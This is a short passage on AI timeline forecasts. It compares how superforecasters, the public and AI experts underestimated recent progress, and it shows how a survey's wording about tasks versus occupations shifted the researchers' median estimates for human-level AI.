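Superforecasters' past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This is evidence against the panel's late dates, though 18 months of progress is a poor guide to how long the last occupations will take to automate.

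Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong. Metaculus' conditions for AGI are odd, but they are specific enough to argue about.

The wording made a larger difference in the 2023 survey of AI academics. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks and 2116 for AI that outperforms them in all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Treating them as two wordings of one question and combining the answers gives 2073. The median for all tasks had been 2059 a year earlier, in a survey that only 17% of the invited researchers answered. That 12-year change, which came from a year of news and a new group of respondents,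 is smaller than the 69-year difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations.
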